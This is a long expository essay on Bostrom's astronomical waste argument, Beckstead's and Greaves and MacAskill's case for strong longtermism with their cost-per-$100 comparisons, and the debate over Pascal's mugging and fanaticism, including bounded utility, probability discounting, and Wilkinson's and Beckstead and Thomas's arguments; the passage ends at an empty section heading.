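# Astronomical waste, strong longtermism and the problem of fanaticism

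## How Bostrom's calculation led to strong longtermism

Astronomical waste is a term in moral philosophy for the good lives that nobody gets to live while the resources of space go unused. Nick Bostrom coined it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that so many people could one day live that even a small cut in the risk of human extinction outweighs almost any other good. Nick Beckstead, and later Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, developed this argument into strong longtermism, the general thesis that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people make today. Much of the resistance to the thesis comes from the way it weighs small probabilities against enormous benefits. Anyone who accepts that trade-off without limit is committed to fanaticism, the claim that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough that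 a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good.

Bostrom's argument starts from the ideas of expected value and the total view. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, so an extra happy life makes the world better and a happy life that never begins is a loss.

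### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. On the estimate he uses, a very advanced civilisation could surround a star with computers that perform 10^42 operations per second. He estimates that a human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or less. The supercluster could therefore run 10^13 × 10^42 = 10^55 operations per second, which is enough for 10^38 simulated minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century that humanity delays settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second.

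A reader who doubts that a simulated brain would have experiences can count only biological people. If each star supports 10^10 of them, the supercluster holds 10^23, and each second of delay still loses more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives. The two estimates differ by sixteen orders of magnitude, so the inputs are clearly very uncertain, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the loss being huge, which it is in both cases.

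Bostrom also assumes that these lives would be worth living, because people able to settle a supercluster could presumably arrange decent conditions in it. He argues that non-utilitarians who value friendship, character or art as well as happiness should also care about the loss, provided they don't give less weight to a person's welfare because many other people exist, or to goods because they come later.

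### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even though technology that arrived one second sooner would bring 10^29 extra lives, a benefit few charities could match. An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. Such an event could mean that humanity never settles space, and losing the whole future is far worse than starting it late.

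If the future lasts T years and produces value at a steady rate, a delay of d years loses a share d/T of the total value, while cutting existential risk by p gains a share p in expectation. The loss and the gain are equal when d = pT. Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if T is only one billion, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. A larger T would justify a longer delay. The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that, for someone who accepts the total view, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" comes down to "Minimize existential risk!"

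The steady rate is a fairly harmless simplification. An article on astronomical waste on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, notes that the universe is about 10 billion years old and seems to be running down slowly. It estimates that a decade of delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, whereas a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

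They also note that people now use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" in two ways. Bostrom meant the value lost by delaying space settlement, while later writers usually mean the loss if humanity dies out and never settles space, which the contributors suggest calling "astronomical stakes". Bostrom himself argued that the delay matters little compared with never settling space.

All of this assumes the total view. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so never being born is no loss, and extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. Bostrom considers two cases. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from the resources of space, extinction would take around 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That would be a terrible loss, but comparable to world poverty or disease, so preventing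 it would be one very important cause among several. If there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive to see the settlement of space, perhaps through medicine that halts ageing, the stakes for them could be astronomical too. Speed would then matter as well as safety, because they must still be alive when the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and Bostrom gives no general answer about how to balance them.

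In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the interests of people now alive. He estimated that if they survived the launch of AI far more capable than humans, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with 40 at present. Launching it would therefore raise their remaining life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. He left the impersonal question, in which future generations count, for later work.

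### From extinction to the whole trajectory

Ten years after Bostrom's paper, Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis at Rutgers, took the argument apart to see which assumptions it really required. In outline it has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
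3. Some things humanity could do would be expected to shape the path of its descendants in "not-ridiculously-small ways".
4. If the future has that much expected value and humanity can shape it to that degree, then from a global perspective what matters most is doing what is best, in expectation, for that path.
5. So that is what matters most.

An expected improvement of one millionth is enough for step 3. "Matters" refers only to how good the consequences are, leaving aside duties and special obligations. "From a global perspective" refers to priorities for the world, which may differ from what a particular person should do. Beckstead says he isn't very confident in the conclusion, but he thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

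The argument from a long future to a valuable one relies on four assumptions, the most important of which is Period Independence. Under this assumption, if history is divided into long periods, such as centuries, how well history goes as a whole depends, by and large, on how well each period goes, and what one period adds doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Beckstead defends this with a story in which world leaders decide, mostly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth the money. Scientists then discover that a vast civilisation, now in an unreachable region of spacetime, planted life on Earth long ago and that its people had wonderful lives. It seems that this discovery shouldn't make the leaders lose interest in the asteroids, but it should if additional good lives count for less the more there have already been.

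Additionality is the assumption that a period in which ordinary good things happen (people exist, and their lives go well) is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. Anyone who holds a strict person-affecting view will reject it. Temporal Impartiality is the assumption that the value of a period doesn't depend on its date. Here Beckstead borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it. With a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury ten years from now is over a hundred times as bad as the same injury a century later, which is hard to believe. Risk Neutrality is the assumption that the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. This is the assumption that can lead to fanaticism, and Beckstead devotes two later chapters to the paradox it creates.

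Together, the four are weaker than the total view. For instance, they are compatible with the position that adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds a threshold above zero.

Beckstead gives humanity and its successors at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if they do, at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying these figures (1% × 1% × 100 trillion years) gives 10 billion expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. A dramatic worldwide success at helping people alive today might make the present century go twice as well, which is worth one extra century. The cut in risk therefore does 100 times as much good, before counting any knock-on effects.

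Most of that comes from the second 1%. Suppose humanity stays on Earth, with a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. The expected future is then 10 million years, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk adds only ten years, and doubling the value of the present century would add ten times as much value. Beckstead defends the 1% by arguing that a lower figure would be overconfident about a question nobody can settle. That is a reason not to put the chance at zero, but a much weaker reason to choose one in a hundred over one in ten thousand, and the conclusion is sensitive to the difference.

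Beckstead's thesis also changed the practical conclusion. In a later paper, Bostrom had proposed that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead replied that this doesn't follow. Lasting changes in values or institutions that fall far short of a catastrophe might still make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better, and might be much easier to bring about. He calls any such lasting shift a trajectory change, counts preventing an existential catastrophe as the extreme case, and argues that making good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones matters most. The US Constitution is a plausible example, because it could easily have been a different document and became hard to alter once it was in force. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mainly sped things up, because someone else would have invented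 it a little later.

Faster progress can still matter through its effect on extinction risk. Beckstead imagines a 1% chance this century of a war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war turns into a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends humanity. Suppose that getting through this dangerous period one year faster lowers the risk of war by a relative 1%. Extinction risk then falls by one in 100 million, which adds 100 expected years, a hundred times the year gained directly. He admits that someone else could produce an equally rough calculation with the opposite sign, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. This leaves ordinary good works with a large and unknown effect on the far future. It is one source of the later worry about cluelessness, the inability to say even in expectation which of two acts has the better consequences.

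### The comparison per $100

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, gave the thesis its standard form. Axiological strong longtermism, the version about how good options are, has two parts. In the most important decision situations facing agents today:

- an option can be near-best overall only if it is also near-best for the far future; and
- any option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

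The far future begins a surprisingly long time from now, say in 100 years. An option is "near-best" if its benefit is close to the largest available, on a scale that starts at no benefit. Benefits are judged by what one can expect given present information, not by what later happens. Greaves and MacAskill first defend a thesis about value, which they support by comparing the benefits of different ways to spend money. They then defend a separate thesis about what people ought to do.

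A version of their paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, but the figures below come from the 2021 working paper. As their benchmark for near-future benefits, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives. They accept that something else may beat bednets, but think nothing is likely to do so by enough to matter.

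Estimating the value of the far future requires the expected number of people still to come. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would contribute 10^32, so a small credence in a very large scenario far outweighs everything else in the sum. Because this makes some readers uneasy, they add two lower estimates. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, with no digital minds and no settlement beyond it. The lowest, 10^14, gives space settlement and digital minds no chance at all. It assumes ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, a typical span for a mammal species.

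| Expected lives saved or added per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%, but Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, and 1% of 0.1% is one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by 10^-5 ÷ 10^7 = 10^-12. Multiplying this by 10^24 future lives gives a trillion expected lives saved per $100, and multiplying by 10^14 gives 100.

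On the lowest estimate, pandemic preparedness and further asteroid detection both save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. Pandemic preparedness falls just short, but asteroid detection falls short by a factor of about 800, mostly because NASA has already found nearly all the large asteroids. That survey cost $71 million up to 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill credit it with 0.05 lives per $100 even on the lowest estimate, twice the figure for bednets. But nobody can fund it again. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would put further asteroid detection ahead of bednets. For someone who thinks chances that small should carry no weight, only AI safety still beats bednets.

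The estimate for AI safety has the least evidence behind it, and Greaves and MacAskill say plainly that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of such work. Assuming 10^14 expected future lives, their inputs could overstate the benefit by a factor of 4,000 and AI safety work would still match bednets. They also give an example in which it would do worse than bednets. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion averts 0.001% of that risk, $100 saves 0.001 lives in expectation. They call that combination of numbers unreasonable, but concede that the matter is contentious. The 4,000-fold margin offers little reassurance to a reader who has no idea how much risk $1 billion would avert.

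AI also broadens the argument's appeal. Preventing extinction is enormously valuable only if the absence of future people is a loss, which people with person-affecting views deny. But if a superintelligent system, or a dictator who controlled one, took over the world, a vast population might well exist anyway, and one can care how well those lives go without holding the total view. Pessimists who expect the future to contain more bad than good also have reason to improve it, even though they have no reason to prolong it.

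Greaves and MacAskill regard a zero rate of pure time preference as a nearly essential assumption. Pure time preference means giving a person's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. It is separate from the other reasons economists have for discounting future money, such as growth (richer people gain less from an extra dollar). At a rate of 1% a year, an endless stream of equally good years is worth only as much as 100 years at full weight. The 10^14 lives of the lowest estimate, spread over a million years, shrink to the equivalent of 10^10, and the AI figure drops from 100 lives per $100 to 0.01, below the figure for bednets. The bigger estimates don't help much, because a life ten thousand years from now has less than 10^-43 of the weight of a present one, so 10^24 such lives together count for less than one person today. Only an enormous population within the next thousand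 years or so could make the total large again, and that is a far more specific forecast than the claim that the future is long. Bostrom said in 2003 that his conclusion would survive some discounting, but since settling a supercluster would take millions of years, this is true only of minute rates.

Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally accept a zero rate, and that the view is reasonably widespread among economists. In the survey they cite, 38% of economists with expertise in discounting accepted it. Beckstead's example of the buried glass seems a better argument for a zero rate than the number of experts who accept it.

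The comparison also holds only at the margin. In 2021 just one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney therefore describe the standard arguments as establishing a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

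### Surviving and flourishing

Despite Beckstead's point about trajectories, reducing extinction risk remained the usual example of what a longtermist should do. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series published that August, shifts the emphasis to improving the futures in which humanity survives. He distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment, for instance by AI. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

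Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Since a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one, the gain would be 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

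The ratio depends heavily on the 10%. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend something like it, arguing that the best futures are a narrow target which people are unlikely to hit by default, but someone who expects a surviving civilisation to reach half of its potential gets a ratio of 4. The ratio also compares the sizes of two whole problems, whereas a donor wants to know how much the next dollar would reduce either. Asteroid surveys have costs and success rates, but nobody has comparable figures for improving the values of the people or machines that will run the world after advanced AI. MacAskill suggests some places to start, including preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI systems good and reflective values, and settling early who may claim resources in space. He regards doubts about whether such work can succeed as the strongest argument against his position, so he claims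 only that the work belongs in "the same ballpark" of priority as preventing catastrophe.

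## Pascal's mugging and the ways to refuse it

Greaves and MacAskill argue for AI safety work by multiplying a one-in-a-trillion change in risk by an enormous number of future lives. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about someone who accepts every multiplication of this kind. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because a chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The mugging's rewards are all finite, so nobody can dismiss it as a puzzle about infinity.

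### The mugger's offer

In his blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

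The threat is almost certainly a lie, but it is hard to make its probability small enough to offset the stakes. On a standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability. A few symbols describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so a vastly bigger threat is hardly less probable than a modest one. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned like this would act on the calculation, while a person would dismiss the threat. He had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

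A common reply to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief there may be another who punishes it, so the infinite rewards cancel. The stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite, and finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. A stranger who says he will kill people unless you pay him is presumably at least slightly more likely to kill them because you refused than because you paid. With numbers this large, even a slight difference gives paying the higher expected value.

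Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains ten livres, and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there might be a one-in-1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres. When the mugger offers 20,000 livres, Pascal replies that he finds this promise far less credible than a promise of 100.

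That is a sensible answer, and Pascal should have stuck to it. But the mugger then claims magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension" and gets Pascal to name a single probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in proportion to their number, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 10^18 ÷ 10^16 = 100 days, minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

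In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complained that these numbers are too small to show the problem, since he would put the chance that a random stranger has magic powers below 1 in 10^18. But once Pascal has assigned the same probability to every promise, the mugger can always name a bigger prize.

### Two meanings of fanaticism

Fanaticism, in the current sense that Kowalczyk sets out in *Saving Fanaticism*, concerns only finite prizes: at any probability p above zero, a large enough one beats a given sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept this:

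1. If the sure good is worth v, some prize is worth more than v/p.
2. A chance p of that prize has an expected value above p × v/p = v, so it beats the sure good.

"Fanaticism" originally had a narrower meaning. Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" used it for the view that any chance of an infinite good beats any finite good. Beckstead kept that meaning in his thesis and called the finite version recklessness. He imagines a shop, run by God, where $20 buys one of three things: a 99% chance of a million extra years of life, a 50% chance of a number of years whose last zeros have faded from the label, or a chance of living forever, with the odds also faded. A reckless customer asks how many zeros there are, while a fanatic in Bostrom's sense takes the chance of living forever without asking about the odds. A reckless person would give up any particular long shot if evidence made it improbable enough,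 but a fanatic would give up only if the probability were exactly zero.

Beckstead also shows that recklessness leads to fanaticism about infinite goods. Suppose someone would give up n happy years for a chance p of some much larger number, k. Living forever is better than living k years, so a chance p of living forever is better than a chance p of k years, and therefore better than n years for sure. This argument works for any n and any p, so it helps little that the mugger says his powers are "strictly finite". Recent writers, including the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, use "fanaticism" for the finite claim, which Beckstead calls recklessness.

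### A ceiling on value

The two-line argument fails if value has a ceiling, because there may then be no prize worth v/p. Suppose the utility of saving V lives is V/(V + 1000). Saving one life has a utility of about 0.001, saving a thousand has a utility of 0.5, and no number of lives reaches 1. A one-in-a-billion gamble therefore has an expected utility below 0.000000001, however many lives the mugger promises, so saving one life for sure is at least about a million times better.

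The St Petersburg game gives another reason to put a ceiling on utility. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the prizes are in units of utility, an expected value maximiser would give up any finite good to play, even though the game will pay out something finite. Kosonen also points out, in the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded.

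The drawback is that differences between large numbers come to matter very little. On the formula above, saving a billion lives instead of a million adds about 0.001 to the score, about as much as saving one life instead of none. Replacing the 1000 with a bigger number means this happens only at larger numbers, but it also weakens the protection against mugging. With 10^20 in its place, and happy days counted instead of lives, someone following the formula would again give Bostrom's mugger the wallet.

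It also matters whether V counts only the lives at stake in the choice, as it has so far, or everyone alive. If it counts everyone, the eight billion people already alive bring the score very close to 1, and one more life adds almost nothing. A one-in-a-billion chance of a vast enough prize is then worth about eight times as much as one life for certain. Whether to gamble therefore depends on how many other people exist. Wilkinson, and Beckstead with Teruji Thomas, count this kind of dependence among the costs of rejecting fanaticism.

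Capping the value of outcomes lets longtermists refuse the mugger, but it also undermines most of their own argument. If the cap is 1 and a million lives score 0.999, the 10^24 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate can add at most 0.001.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Probability discounting treats outcomes whose probability falls below some small threshold as if they could not happen, without changing their value. The naturalist Buffon proposed something like this in the eighteenth century. More recently, Bradley Monton has argued that people ought to discount in this way, and Nicholas Smith that it is permissible. In the simplest version that Kosonen describes, you drop every outcome below the threshold and calculate expected utility as if one of the remaining outcomes were certain to occur. With a threshold of one in a billion, Pascal keeps his wallet. Smith's version might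 not lead him to refuse. The mugger's gamble has finitely many outcomes, and for such gambles Smith allows the threshold to be lower than any relevant probability.

Kosonen objects that discounters can end up paying for something they could have had for free, a trap known as a money pump. In an example with made-up figures, Ann ignores probabilities below one in a million and otherwise values money in proportion to its amount.

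1. Ann holds a raffle ticket with a one-in-600,000 chance of winning $6 million. This is above her threshold, so the ticket is worth about $10 to her.
2. A bookmaker says that if the ticket wins, he will offer to swap the $6 million for a coin toss that pays $60 million on heads and nothing on tails. If she gives him $1 now, he will never make the offer.
3. Ann looks ahead and sees that she would accept the swap, because the toss has an expected value of $30 million and a half is not a tiny probability.
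4. So if she keeps her dollar, she really holds a one-in-1.2-million chance of $60 million. That is below her threshold, and she counts it as worthless.
5. She pays the dollar.

If Ann had kept the dollar and later turned down the swap, she would have had the same ticket and been $1 richer whatever happened. Her preferences violate the axiom of Independence, which says that if you prefer one thing to another, you should also prefer any given chance of the first to the same chance of the second. She prefers the coin toss to $6 million, but prefers a small chance of $6 million to the same small chance of the coin toss.

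Ann could avoid the fee in this case by resolving in advance to refuse the swap, but Kosonen has another case where that resolution leads to a worse problem. Suppose there is a two-in-a-million chance that Ann will face a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of a trivial gain, and that otherwise she gets the trivial gain for sure. The disaster has a probability of 0.98 in a million, so she ignores it. If the gamble comes up, the bookmaker will let her swap it for a certainty of getting nothing, and again he charges a fee now to withdraw that offer. To avoid the fee, she must resolve to refuse the swap. If the gamble then came up, she would have to accept a 49% chance of disaster, however terrible, for the sake of a trivial gain.

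In a related money pump, a discounter will pay a substantial sum to raise the chance of a great prize from just below the threshold to just above it. The rule is meant to stop people worrying about tiny probabilities, but near the threshold it makes them care intensely about tiny differences in probability. Kosonen considers this less serious because the discounter at least gets something for the money.

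She concludes that the Independence money pump greatly undermines discounting. Her argument is convincing against discounting as a general theory of rational choice, but it doesn't support paying the mugger. She notes that people with unbounded utilities are also vulnerable to money pumps in cases with infinitely many outcomes.

### Doubting bigger promises more

Pascal's first instinct was to believe the mugger less as the promise grew. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled reason for doing so, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2013. In a world of X people, only a handful can decide the fate of all the others, so a random person has roughly a one in X chance of being among them. Anyone told that they can save X people should therefore start by giving the claim a probability of about one in X. A promise ten times as big is then a tenth as credible, so the expected number of lives saved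 stays the same however large the promise.

The main difficulty is that hardly any evidence could ever change your mind. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros), then tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls. The victim started with a probability of one in a googolplex, and overcoming that takes on the order of 10^100 bits of evidence, far more than a human brain could take in. So the victim has to insist that the mugger is lying, even after seeing the sky open. Then a colleague proposes a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the observations but implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. The victim must reject that theory too, even though a rule for dealing with muggers shouldn't settle questions in physics.

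Yudkowsky describes a partial fix. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability then rises from 1/X to a billion/X, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. The victim should pay, while still almost certain that the promise is false. Yudkowsky found this "overly clever" and said that if he were the victim, he would instead question his original probability. He still knew of no better proposal than combining Hanson's penalty with the usual penalty for complexity.

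Hanson's reasoning also fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone. One very long life doesn't put anyone in charge of many people, so to cover this case the penalty would have to apply to stretches of life as well as to people.

### Are longtermist choices muggings?

Longtermists claim that people alive today can affect the fate of 10^24 others, so Hanson's penalty applies to them too, but Yudkowsky argued that they have enough evidence to overcome it. He considered a much larger future, in which 10^80 centuries of life depend on the 100 billion or so humans who live near its beginning. The starting probability of being one of those humans is about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes some 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around and finds themselves on Earth has far more. He regretted that people had begun to call any high-stakes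 charity a Pascal's mugging, because high stakes don't make a probability low.

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, but they doubt that the probabilities are small enough for the objection to apply to society as a whole. The probability they give for $1 billion of AI safety spending, one in 100,000, is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. The EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging makes a similar comparison with voting, which people don't regard as a case of Pascal's mugging either.

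The comparison is weaker for individual donors. If the effect is proportional to the money, a gift of $10,000 changes the probability by one in ten billion, and a gift of $100 changes it by one in a trillion. Someone who ignores any chance of making a difference smaller than one in a million will approve of the billion dollars but reject each of the ten million $100 gifts that make it up.

The best argument for judging gifts one at a time is that a donor controls only her own. Her choice doesn't affect whether others give, and her $100 will almost certainly change nothing. Judging gifts together also requires a rule for grouping them: her own gifts over a lifetime, everyone's gifts to one charity, or everyone's gifts to any long shot. If you could choose any group you liked, you could push almost any series of independent gambles over the threshold.

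Judging each choice singly, however, makes the verdict depend on how the money is divided among donors. Ten million donors who each follow the rule will withhold a billion dollars that they all agree would be well spent. Similarly, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, so a driver who judged each mile singly would never wear one. Over half a million miles, that adds up to about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying from not wearing one. Monton and Smith therefore say that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, though Kosonen points out that this doesn't stop her money pumps.

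Judging many people's choices together seems better here, partly because it doesn't strengthen the mugger's case. Ten million gifts to AI safety make success ten million times more likely than one gift does. But if ten million people pay Bostrom's mugger, the outcome for all of them depends on whether he has the powers he claims, and the probability of that stays at one in 10 quadrillion.

The conflict also arises only if the cutoff applies to the chance of making a difference, whereas the simplest version of discounting applies it to the probability of an outcome. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe is far above one in a million, so someone who discounts this way must count even a one-in-a-trillion change in that risk. The cutoff does remove the most speculative futures, such as the settlement of the solar system, whose one-in-a-billion chance is used in the estimate of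 10^18 lives.

Unless we add a cutoff, the seat-belt comparison doesn't rule out acting on much smaller probabilities. In Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing from realistic credences about how everyday acts might affect humanity's future. If there are 10^24 lives to come and buying the pint cut the risk of extinction by one in 10^22, it would save 100 of those lives in expectation.

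One answer is that nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to act on it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert could be wrong by just one in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25, so even a convinced fanatic can't be confident that the donation beats saving one life for sure. It isn't even clear whether buying the pint raises or lowers the risk. The $100 gift is less vulnerable to this objection, because its one-in-a-trillion figure is off only by the same factor as the estimate for $1 billion.

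## Dyson's wager and Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) stipulates the long shot's tiny probability, so that no one can ignore it on the grounds that they can't estimate it, and argues that the long shot is still better than the safer option.

In Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would spend it on bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that computation could go on forever with a finite supply of energy if the machines hibernate from time to time and the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. There is some tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that the research would succeed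 only because of the $2,000 and lead to infinitely many blissful simulated lives.

Anyone who maximises expected value and accepts the total view must fund the research. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he offers four arguments for accepting it. None of them assumes expected value theory. They start from weaker principles that many of the theory's critics accept, so those critics must answer them too. The infinite prize isn't essential because, as Beckstead showed, anyone who accepts such long shots for finite prizes must also accept them for infinite ones.

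He also argues that the intuition is poor evidence. In experiments he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong to ignore a probability of one in 10^100. Experience can expose the mistake of treating 1% as zero, because 1% events happen often.

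Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value does well only over many repetitions, and that a human life is too short for the long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so if everyone gambles, some of the gambles will succeed. This reply works when the gambles are independent, but in Dyson's Wager every donor's gamble depends on the structure of the same universe, and if the universe has the wrong structure, they all lose.

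### Millions of small steps

The first argument starts with saving one life for certain. It seems better to save 10^10 lives with a probability of 0.999999, and better still to save some vastly larger number with a probability of 0.999999². Each further step multiplies the chance of success by 0.999999 and enormously increases the number of lives at stake. After about 13.8 million steps the chance is one in a million, and after about 230 million it is one in 10^100. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

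*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) developed the same reasoning from chapter 6 of Beckstead's thesis. In its story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

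They show that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory, their term for a fanatical one, implies that trading all the way to the last ticket is an improvement. A timid theory implies that, in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. They largely leave the third option, denying transitivity, to other writers.

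Wilkinson concedes that timidity may seem easy to accept at this stage. Beckstead and Thomas think it is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer proposes a change that would make the machine save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of failure, in which case it would still save 999. That is clearly better. A second change would raise the number saved to 100,000 if the machine works and lower it to 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives if it works and none if it fails. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory may imply that no number of lives could make up for that drop, in which case it must reject one of the engineer's changes.

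The formula V/(V + 1000), the earlier example of a ceiling on utility, leads to rejecting the seventh change. This is hard to defend, because that change would save ten billion lives instead of one billion if the machine worked, and would lead to only one more death in the 1% of cases where it failed.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a problem with recklessness by imagining descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that nobody can ever create infinite value. These descendants can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking, even as they grow more confident that the search is hopeless, because they never become certain.

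### Raising the stakes

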